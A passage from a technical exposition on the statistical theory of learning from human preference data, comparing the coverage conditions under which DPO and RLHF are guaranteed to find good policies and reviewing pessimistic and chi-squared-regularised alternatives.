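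Let $g(x,y)$ be the estimated reward minus the true one. If two responses come independently from $\mu$, the mean squared error of the estimated reward difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\big[(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\big(g(x,y)\big).$$

The variance takes the place of the mean square, and adding a constant to $g$ leaves it unchanged. The error-translation lemma carries over. If no response to the prompt has a density ratio above $C$, then

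$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(g) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(g-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g])^2\big] \le C\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(g).$$

The first step holds because a variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any constant, and the second is the lemma itself.

When rewards are linear, $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(w^\top(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2))\big)$. The data therefore carry information about $w$ only in the directions of feature differences within a prompt. Kim and colleagues build this into their definition of coverage. They subtract the policy's mean feature vector for each prompt before computing the covariance:

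$$\mathbb{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)^\top\Big],\qquad \bar\phi_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)].$$

The coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which $u^\top\mathbb{V}(\pi)u \le C\,u^\top\mathbb{V}(\mu)u$ in every direction $u$. Applying the variance argument to $g = u^\top\phi$ shows that the coefficient never exceeds the maximum density ratio. It can be much smaller.

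The subtraction can change whether a dataset counts as covering a direction. Suppose a response has two features, whether it is correct and whether it is long. The data compare a long correct answer with a short correct one for the first prompt, and a long wrong answer with a short wrong one for the second. Correctness and length both vary across the dataset, so every direction is covered according to the ordinary covariance from the previous section. But the two answers in each pair are equally correct, so the comparisons show how much people value length and nothing about how much they value correctness, no matter how many such pairs there are. The centred covariance is zero in the direction of correctness, so the coefficient is infinite, as it should be, for a policy that gives both correct and wrong answers to the same prompt.

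One limitation of the centred version is that a policy with a single fixed response to each prompt has no variance, so its coefficient is zero whatever the data contain. To judge how much better such a policy is than the data source, one needs to cover the difference between their mean features. For a single prompt, the corresponding coefficient is

$$\big(\bar\phi_\pi-\bar\phi_\mu\big)^\top\,\mathbb{V}(\mu)^{-1}\,\big(\bar\phi_\pi-\bar\phi_\mu\big),$$

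which is the mean-feature version of the previous section applied to differences.

Features also help only if responses share them. Kim and colleagues analyse a problem with no prompts in which every response has its own feature and the target policy is nearly uniform. They consider data policies whose parameters differ from the target's by at most $R$, measured as the sum of absolute differences. The worst coefficient among these policies is of the order of $e^R$, so the growth is again exponential.

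Comparisons also give little information about the size of a reward difference when people nearly always choose the same response. If people choose one response with probability $P$, the standard error of the estimated reward difference after $n$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{nP(1-P)}$. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.06 when the two rewards are equal and 0.30 when they differ by 4.5, where people choose the better response 98.9% of the time. Guarantees for preference learning therefore include a factor for the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve in addition to coverage.

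### Learning about an unseen response

Song and colleagues use a small example to show how comparisons between two responses can reveal the reward of a third. There is no prompt, the reference policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their paper sets the reward weights to $(10, 1)$, which makes the unseen response the worst of the three and contradicts the conclusion they draw. The weights $(1, 10)$ give the intended result. With unlimited comparisons and $\beta = 5$, DPO produces the probabilities in the last column:

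| Response | Features | Reward | In the data | Reference probability | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| $y_2$ | $(½, ½)$ | 5.5 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| $y_3$ | $(0, 1)$ | 10 | No | 0.33 | 0.64 |

We can infer from the comparisons that the reward of $y_2$ is 4.5 higher than that of $y_1$. The features change by $(-½, ½)$ from $y_1$ to $y_2$ and by the same amount from $y_2$ to $y_3$, so a linear reward must also be 4.5 higher for $y_3$ than for $y_2$. The comparisons don't determine the two weights separately, since adding the same number to both changes no comparison. But the features of each response add up to 1, so this only adds a constant to every reward and leaves the differences between rewards unchanged.

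The policies in the example are log-linear in the same features, so DPO's implicit reward is also linear in them. Training raises the odds of $y_2$ over $y_1$ from 1 to $e^{4.5/5}$, about 2.46. Because the parameters are shared, the odds of $y_3$ over $y_2$ also become 2.46. The recorded responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both lose probability, even though people preferred $y_2$ in nearly 99% of comparisons. This happens at every value of $\beta$, because the reward of $y_2$ is the average of the three rewards and the exponential of an average is less than the average of the exponentials.

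By the density ratio, the data do not cover $y_3$ at all. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often, the coefficient based on mean feature differences is 9 for a policy that always gives $y_3$, so extrapolation is possible but magnifies errors. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of 0.30 in the first reward difference becomes 0.6 in the difference between $y_3$ and $y_1$. The conclusion also depends entirely on linearity. If $y_3$ were a terrible response, the comparisons and the coefficient would be the same, and DPO would still give it 64% of the probability.

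This kind of extrapolation is not guaranteed even when the linear model is right. Song and colleagues note that if the data contain a response whose features are almost identical to those of the best one, a small error may lead training to favour that response instead. The resulting policy is still nearly optimal.

### Experiments with shared and separate features

Several researchers had observed that DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, even though the loss is meant to favour the preferred one. Song and colleagues propose extrapolation as a possible explanation and test it in two simulations.

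The first has 100 possible responses with 16 features each. Ninety-nine of the feature vectors are random, with entries whose absolute values add up to 1, and the last is $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The reward weight is 5 for the first feature and a random number between −2 and 2 for each of the others, which makes the last response the best. The data consist of 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, whose features span all 16 dimensions. Song and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another by fitting a reward model and optimising against it with a KL penalty. In both cases, the average log-probability of a sample of preferred responses fell, while the log-probability of the best response, which never appeared in the data, rose.

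The second simulation removes the features, so that a comparison between two responses gives no information about any other response. There are 500 responses with random rewards between −10 and 10, and the data contain 10,000 comparisons among the first 250. Over 5,000 steps of DPO, the average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose. This time the data gave no information about which unseen responses were good, so the increase went to good and bad ones alike.

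The direction of that change results from how the policy represents probabilities. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses, so without shared features it does not determine how much probability the unseen responses should have. In an ordinary softmax policy, each response has a parameter $\theta_y$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. A gradient step raises the preferred response's parameter and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. Starting from a uniform policy, the recorded responses' parameters spread out while their sum stays constant. The sum of their exponentials therefore grows, and the unseen responses lose probability.

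Song and colleagues' printed formula for their policies omits the exponential, possibly by mistake, which makes probabilities proportional to the parameters. With that formula and small steps, the sum of the squared parameters stays constant, rather than their sum. The sum of the recorded responses' parameters shrinks, and the unseen responses gain probability. In the three-response example without shared features, the probability of $y_3$ would end at 0.31 with the exponential and 0.35 without it, although both policies fit the comparisons perfectly. The simulation therefore shows that DPO can raise the probability of arbitrary unseen responses, but not that it always will.

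Some decline in probability is also unavoidable because the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over new samples from the reference policy is minus the forward KL, and so is negative for any policy that differs from the reference policy. According to Song and colleagues, *From $r$ to $Q^*$* explains the falling probabilities by assuming that the preferred responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's output, so their average log-probability has to fall. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic that both responses in each pair came from the reference policy. Then the average over preferred and rejected responses together has to fall, but the preferred ones could still become more probable.

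A falling probability of preferred responses is therefore weak evidence about whether training is going well. That depends on which responses gain the lost probability. In the first simulation, the comparisons covered the feature differences needed to identify the best response, and the learner had the correct features from the start. A language model learns its own features, which may change during tuning, so nobody can check in the same way whether a set of preference pairs covers the differences that matter.

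## The coverage that DPO needs and the coverage that RLHF needs

DPO and RLHF with a reward model learn from the same preference pairs, but their guarantees require different coverage. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage. Local KL-ball coverage is enough for RLHF, provided that the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range. They offer this difference as one explanation of why RLHF often does better than DPO in experiments. In their analysis, the responses in the data come from the reference policy, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

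### From reward errors to lost value

Let $\hat r$ be a learned reward function, $J_{\hat r}$ the objective $J$ with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises $J_{\hat r}$. Write $g = \hat r - r^*$ for the reward error. The KL penalty is the same in both objectives, so $J(\pi) = J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ for every policy $\pi$. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g].$$

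The bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $J_{\hat r}$. If the learned reward overrates the responses of $\hat\pi$ by 0.3 on average and those of $\pi^*$ by 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out.

The inequality applies to RLHF if its second stage finds the optimum. It also applies to DPO if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives positive probability to everything the policy might produce, because the policy is then the exact optimum for its own implicit reward.

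In the earlier proof for the pessimistic learner, the error on the chosen arm dropped out because a lower confidence bound never overestimates the reward. Here $\hat r$ can overestimate it, so the error on $\hat\pi$'s own responses remains, and the data must cover $\hat\pi$ as well as $\pi^*$. We don't know $\hat\pi$ before training, but either global coverage or local KL-ball coverage ensures that the data cover it.

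Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big] \le \epsilon_r.$$

For DPO, $\hat r$ is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, where $Z(x)$ is a single number for each prompt $x$. The assumption that $\hat r$ itself is accurate is stronger than training can justify, because comparisons can make only reward differences accurate, with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ comparisons. A proof that DPO fails is more convincing if it holds even under this stronger assumption.

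The assumption is still much weaker than accuracy at every response. According to Song and colleagues, the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent often relies on that stronger assumption, which supervised learning does not satisfy in general.

### A policy that fits the data and fails

Song and colleagues' counterexample has no prompt and three responses, of which the reference policy gives only two. The version below has $\beta = 1$ and an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low for both of those responses:

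| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Optimal policy | Policy consistent with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.662 |
| $y_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.243 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | Any | 0 | 0.095 |

For the optimal policy, $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$. With the same $Z$, an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low multiplies the optimal probability by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$. The two seen responses therefore have a total probability of about 0.905, and the remaining 0.095 goes to $y_3$. The mean squared error is only 0.01, because it is averaged over responses from the reference policy, which never produces $y_3$. But the reverse KL contains the term $0.095\log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so $J = -\infty$.

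A smaller error moves less probability to $y_3$, but any positive amount makes the loss infinite. The share that goes to $y_3$ is $1 - e^{-0.1/\beta}$, which grows as $\beta$ shrinks and is 63% at $\beta = 0.1$.

More comparisons would not rule this policy out, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and this policy gives them probabilities in the ratio $e$ to 1, as the optimal policy does. Every policy of the form $(0.731a,\ 0.269a,\ 1-a)$ with $0 < a \le 1$ minimises the expected DPO loss. Minimising the loss therefore does not keep $a$ near 1, but the average-accuracy assumption does when $\epsilon_r$ is small.

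Local KL-ball coverage holds in this example for a ball of any radius. A policy with finite reverse KL assigns no probability to $y_3$, so its density ratio is at most $1/0.5 = 2$. Only global coverage fails, because some policies outside every ball assign probability to $y_3$. Local coverage bounds the density ratio only for policies inside the ball, so it is not enough for a method that may return a policy outside it.

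The example improves on an earlier one in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which has the same reference policy and a single comparison, won by $y_1$. If a policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$, its DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is smallest at $b = 0$, however small $a$ is, so the policy $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ is a minimiser. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because RLHF's optimum gives $y_3$ zero probability. Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy RLHF can find minimises the DPO loss, so the policies RLHF can find are a proper subset of those DPO can find.

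Song and colleagues object that this example requires people to always prefer $y_1$, which means an infinite reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model. The example also allows arbitrarily large errors in the implicit reward. Their own example has bounded rewards and small errors on the responses that the reference policy gives.

The same failure affects identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, which pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target. With the reference policy above, its exact minimiser satisfies

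$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{p^*(y_1\succ y_2) - \tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues print $p^*/\beta$ on the right, overlooking that each pair can occur in either order, but this does not affect the argument. People prefer $y_1$ in 73% of comparisons, so at $\beta = 1$ the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.26. Their sum can be anything above zero, and if it is less than 1, the remainder goes to $y_3$ and the reverse KL is infinite. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods that contrast preferred and rejected responses fail in the same way.

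DPO does not control even the forward KL, which is an average over the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues consider a response with reference probability $1/n^4$ whose implicit reward is too high by $n$, with no error elsewhere. The mean squared error is $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$, but the forward KL is at least about $n/\beta - 4\log n$. For $n = 100$, $\beta = 1$ and true rewards near zero, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the forward KL is about 82. The policy almost always gives this response, which the reference policy gives once in 100 million attempts.

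### Why global coverage is enough for DPO

Suppose that no policy has a density ratio above $C_{\text{glo}}$. Song and colleagues draw $y_1$ from $\pi^*$ and $y_2$ from the DPO policy $\hat\pi$, and bound the loss in three steps:

$$\begin{aligned} J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) &\le \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[g(y_2) - g(y_1)\big]\\ &\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[(g(y_2)-g(y_1))^2\big]}\\ &\le C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g(y_2)-g(y_1))^2\big]} \le C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}. \end{aligned}$$

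The first line is the inequality for lost value. The second holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square. The third holds because the density ratio of a pair is the product of two ratios, each at most $C_{\text{glo}}$, and the square root of $C_{\text{glo}}^2$ is $C_{\text{glo}}$. The last expectation is twice the variance of $g$ under the reference policy, so it is at most $2\epsilon_r$. The proof uses only differences in $g$, so it also works with the weaker accuracy that comparisons can provide.

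Applying the error-translation lemma to each policy separately gives a better bound:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big(\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}} + \sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}\big)\sqrt{\epsilon_r},$$

where $C_{\hat\pi}$ and $C_{\pi^*}$ are the largest density ratios of the two policies. If both are 100 and $\epsilon_r$ is 0.0001, the bound falls from 1.4 to 0.2. This form also makes it explicit that only two policies matter. DPO needs global coverage because the average-accuracy assumption does not limit which policy $\hat\pi$ can be.

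The guarantee has little practical value for a language model. The global constant is at least about $10^{470}$ for responses of 100 tokens, so no realistic dataset could make the bound small.

### What a bounded reward does for RLHF

Now suppose that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy earns $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]$ under the learned objective and pays no penalty. The RLHF policy $\hat\pi$ maximises that objective, so it does at least as well:

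$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r].$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues derive the same limit from the formula for the optimal policy. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 20 nats, the radius used earlier for the KL ball. If the true rewards lie in the same range, $\pi^*$ is also inside the ball. Local KL-ball coverage with radius $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$ then bounds both density ratios by $C_\varepsilon$, and the proof for DPO carries over:

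$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le C_\varepsilon\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}.$$

In the three-response example, RLHF never gives $y_3$, because a finite reward cannot raise a probability of zero. If the reward model scores $y_1$ at 0.9 and $y_2$ at 0.1, the mean squared error is again 0.01. The policy then gives $y_1$ 69% of the time instead of 73%, and the loss is about 0.004. If both scores are 0.1 too low, as in the DPO example, the errors cancel and RLHF finds the optimal policy.

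Song and colleagues assume that the data cover a whole ball of policies, and suspect that covering the optimal one is not enough. Their RLHF policy receives no new human judgements and never gives a response that the reference policy could not give. It benefits from new samples because they make it possible to measure and penalise the reverse KL during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, misstates this theorem. It defines partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone, says that this is enough for RLHF, and attributes RLHF's advantage to exploration, in which online methods discover good responses that the data do not cover.

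### Is the KL-ball condition needed?

A bounded reward gives RLHF more than a limit on its KL divergence. It also caps the density ratio at every response, by the calculation that gave the earlier bound for $\pi^*$:

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y')/\beta}\big]} \le \frac{e^{R'/\beta}}{e^{-R'/\beta}} = e^{2R'/\beta}.$$

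The guarantee for the exact RLHF optimum therefore needs no separate coverage assumption when the data come from the reference policy, since $e^{2R'/\beta}$ can replace $C_\varepsilon$. This also makes the guarantee much tighter. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{2R'/\beta}$ is about $5\times10^8$, while the KL-ball constant for responses of 100 tokens was at least $10^{468}$. The KL-ball condition requires the data to cover every policy in the ball, including many that RLHF could never return. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* on the $e^{2R'/\beta}$ cap and remark that earlier studies had largely overlooked it.

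The KL-ball condition is still useful when training stops short of the optimum, as it does in practice. If the policy scores $\alpha$ below the optimum on the learned objective, the bound on its reverse KL rises only to $(2R'+\alpha)/\beta$, and the bound on the loss increases by $\alpha$. But the cap on the density ratio no longer holds. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. Moving 1% of the optimum's probability to a response with reference probability $e^{-100}$ lowers the learned objective by at most about 0.11, yet raises the ratio for that response to about $3\times10^{41}$, as in the earlier example. Local KL-ball coverage would bound the resulting error, but only with a constant at least that large. Song and colleagues say it is unclear whether RLHF needs the condition at all.

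A cap of $5\times10^8$ is still too large for a useful guarantee. With $\epsilon_r = 0.0001$, even the sharper bound with separate square roots is about 440, whereas no policy can lose more than 2 in reward alone. The actual ratios may be much smaller than the cap, in which case a bound based on them would be tighter.

The dependence on the reward error can also be improved. The derivation of the optimal policy implies an exact formula for the loss,

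$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and a KL divergence between two nearby policies is roughly quadratic in their difference. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use this structure to show that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[g^2],$$

where $\pi_f$ is the optimal policy for some reward function between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. If the density ratio of $\pi_f$ is at most $C$, the loss is at most $C\epsilon_r/\beta$. For $C = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_r = 10^{-6}$, this is 0.001, compared with 0.14 from the first bound. With an error that falls as $1/N$, halving the loss then takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The lemma is not specific to RLHF. It applies to DPO too, as long as the data cover the policies between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$.

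### What "necessary" means

Song and colleagues say that global coverage is necessary for DPO, but they prove only that without it, at least one policy satisfies the average-accuracy assumption and has $J = -\infty$. The optimal policy also satisfies the assumption, and the theorem does not determine which policy training will find. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the statistics of each method and not its optimisation.

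In their own example, ordinary DPO training finds the optimal policy. Suppose each response has a separate softmax parameter and training starts from the reference policy. A response with zero probability keeps zero probability after any finite change in the parameters. Training therefore changes only the relative probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and ends at $(0.731, 0.269, 0)$. If the reference policy instead gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-12}$, the final probability of $y_3$ is slightly lower than that.

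With shared parameters, the outcome is harder to predict. Xu and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. The preference data covered only some of the response pairs for each prompt. DPO gave some responses missing from the data a higher probability than the reference policy did, in one case 0.23 instead of 0.11. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but PPO gave them low probability and learned the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it generates during training.

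This experiment shows that training can move probability to unseen responses, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. The reference policy gave the response 11% of the time, so doubling its probability gives a density ratio of only about 2. The theorem also assumes that the data distribution is the same as the reference policy, but here the two differed because the response was missing from the preference data.

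### Infinite losses and exact zeros

The infinite loss requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which is rare for language models. If the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the DPO policy is otherwise as in the table, the reverse KL is about 2.4, and so is the loss if the true reward for $y_3$ is 0. Global coverage now holds with a constant of $10^{12}$, but Song and colleagues' bound of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}$ is about $10^{11}$, which is far too large to be informative about the actual loss.

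The KL term grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the reference probability of the unseen response, but it can still become large for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, the response has probability $e^{-1000}$. A policy that gives that response 9.5% of the time has a reverse KL of about 95.

Nearly all of this loss comes from the penalty rather than from lower reward. If $y_3$ has a true reward of −1, the DPO policy in the table earns 0.57 on average, compared with 0.73 for the optimal policy, which is a modest decline in response quality. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) similarly notes that a policy can be very close to the optimal one in its probabilities and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. It adds that analyses of RLHF often assume bounded density ratios, which rules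 out such cases.

The forward-KL construction is therefore more worrying for language models. Its reference policy gives every response a positive probability, yet the DPO policy produces one arbitrary response almost every time. If that response is bad, the policy has low quality as well as a large KL divergence. The construction requires a very large error in the implicit reward at one rare response, which a small average error does not rule out.

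### A bound on one reward but not the other

RLHF's guarantee assumes that the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$ for every response, including those missing from the data. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. The comparison would be fairer if both rewards were bounded or both were unbounded.

If the reward model's scores are unbounded, RLHF can fail in the same way. Suppose the reference probability of $y_3$ is again $10^{-12}$, and the reward model scores the three responses at 1, 0 and 26. At $\beta = 1$, RLHF then returns the same policy as in the DPO example, with 9.5% of the probability on $y_3$. The error on $y_3$ adds less than $10^{-9}$ to the mean squared error, which would be too little to detect from the data. If training clips all scores to between −1 and 1, the probability of $y_3$ stays below $10^{-11}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample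 would apply to RLHF if the reward of $y_3$ could grow without limit, but call this unrealistic.

They defend the different treatment on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards before using them in training, whereas no natural set of policies limits the implicit reward in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues give the same defence. It is convincing for clipping but less so for normalisation, because subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation rescales an extreme score without limiting it.

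Clipping DPO's implicit reward on the recorded pairs would not fix it either. In the example, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.28 for $y_1$ and −0.72 for $y_2$, both already between −1 and 1. The problem is the probability of $y_3$, a response that does not appear in the training data. A reward model scores each response separately, so its output can be clipped for any response. A policy's probabilities have to add up to one, so limiting them on the recorded responses does not control the probabilities of the others.

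Song and colleagues consider an idealised version of DPO that has the same guarantee as RLHF. It discards every policy whose reverse KL exceeds $2R'/\beta$ and then minimises the DPO loss. Under the same accuracy assumption, the resulting policy's performance loss is of order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\epsilon_r}$. Nobody can check every policy this way, so their practical algorithm, HyPO, adds a reverse-KL penalty estimated from new samples to the DPO loss.

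Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, describes a stricter restriction that removes the difference. If DPO searches only among policies that are optimal for some reward function in the reward model's class, it returns the same policy as exact RLHF. When that class is bounded, every candidate policy also obeys the cap on density ratios.

RLHF and DPO therefore need different coverage because they may return different sets of policies, not because of the form of the DPO loss. RLHF can easily restrict its policies by clipping scores and measuring the penalty on its own samples. Standard DPO does neither, and adding a reverse-KL constraint means that training is no longer purely offline.

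### The conjecture about single-policy coverage

Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a reverse-KL penalty cannot succeed with coverage of the optimal policy alone. The penalty is too weak to act as pessimism, they suggest, since a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still have an exponentially large density ratio. An earlier algorithm does succeed under this coverage by using explicit pessimism, but it is computationally intractable.

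Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1. One bad response has reference probability 0.0001 and a true reward of −1, and all the others have a reward of 0. The optimal policy is almost the same as the reference policy, so its density ratio never exceeds about 1.0001. If the reward model scores the bad response at 1 and is right about the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.0004. Yet the RLHF policy gives the bad response with probability

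$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{10}}{0.0001\,e^{10} + 0.9999} \approx 0.69,$$

and its loss is about 1.26. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain the bad response about twice. Even if it lost both comparisons, that would be little evidence for a precise score.

The example is consistent with the cap on density ratios, which is $e^{20}$ here. A bounded reward gives the exact RLHF optimum a finite guarantee, but the bound can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. The conjecture is therefore plausible for guarantees that avoid this growth. Wu and colleagues later proved a guarantee for RLHF without pessimism that allows exponential growth in $1/\beta$.

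## Using fixed preference data when only a good policy is covered

In a bandit problem with numerical rewards, a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover one good policy. Such data can also be enough with preference pairs, but comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of the reward, and pessimistic estimates are hard to compute for a language model. Most of the methods below aim for a high average true reward, $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$, which is $J(\pi)$ without the KL penalty.

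### Pessimistic reward estimation

The first guarantees were for linear rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail in cases where a policy trained on a pessimistic version of that reward converges at a near-optimal rate.

Suppose people compared responses A and B 1,000 times and chose A 73% of the time, which puts A's reward about 1 above B's. They compared C with B once and chose C. If rewards can differ by at most 2, maximum likelihood puts C's reward 2 above B's, and a greedy learner picks C. A pessimistic learner considers every reward function whose log-likelihood is within, say, 3 of the maximum. Under all of these functions, A's reward is at least 0.82 above B's, but C's can be more than 1 below B's, so the learner picks A.

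For a general reward class, the learner chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\nu[r]\big),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons well and $\nu$ is a fixed comparison distribution over responses. In the example, $\nu$ always gives B. Without the second term, adding a constant to $r$ would change the minimum, although no comparison could detect the constant. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for general reward classes that requires coverage of only one target policy. Apart from details that differ between the two papers, the coverage coefficient is

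$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[g]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2))^2\big]},\qquad g = r - r^*,$$

where the denominator averages over the recorded pairs. If $\nu$ is the data distribution and both responses in each pair come from it, the coefficient is at most half the largest density ratio. With linear rewards, it becomes a mean-feature coefficient. If $\nu$ were the target policy itself, the coefficient would be zero, but the learner would then have to know a good policy already.

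Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that when people compare whole runs with many steps, learning requires this preference version of coverage, and ordinary coverage of state-action pairs is not enough. Suppose a run has two steps with a choice of left or right at each, and the data compare only left-then-right with right-then-left. Each action appears in half the runs at each step. If left is better than right by $a$ at the first step and by $b$ at the second, a learner can estimate only $a - b$ from these comparisons, but it needs $a + b$ to judge the policy that always goes left. A learner that observed the reward at each step could learn both $a$ and $b$.

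These algorithms have to find the worst plausible reward function for every policy they consider. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can run this search on a language model without departing from the theory. They look instead for an easily computed penalty that has the same effect.

### Why a chi-squared penalty limits the error

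The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is

$$D(\pi) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

The second moment of the density ratio, written $C_2(\pi)$ here, equals $1+2D(\pi)$, so penalising $D$ means penalising poor coverage directly. A simplified version of Huang and colleagues' proof shows why this works. Let $g=\hat r-r^*$ be the error of a learned reward, and let $\epsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of its reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. The variance of $g$ within a prompt is then $\epsilon^2/2$ on average, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

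$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\big| \le \sqrt{2D(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\epsilon^2/2} = \epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}.$$

Now let $\hat\pi$ maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta D(\pi)$. For any other policy $\pi$,

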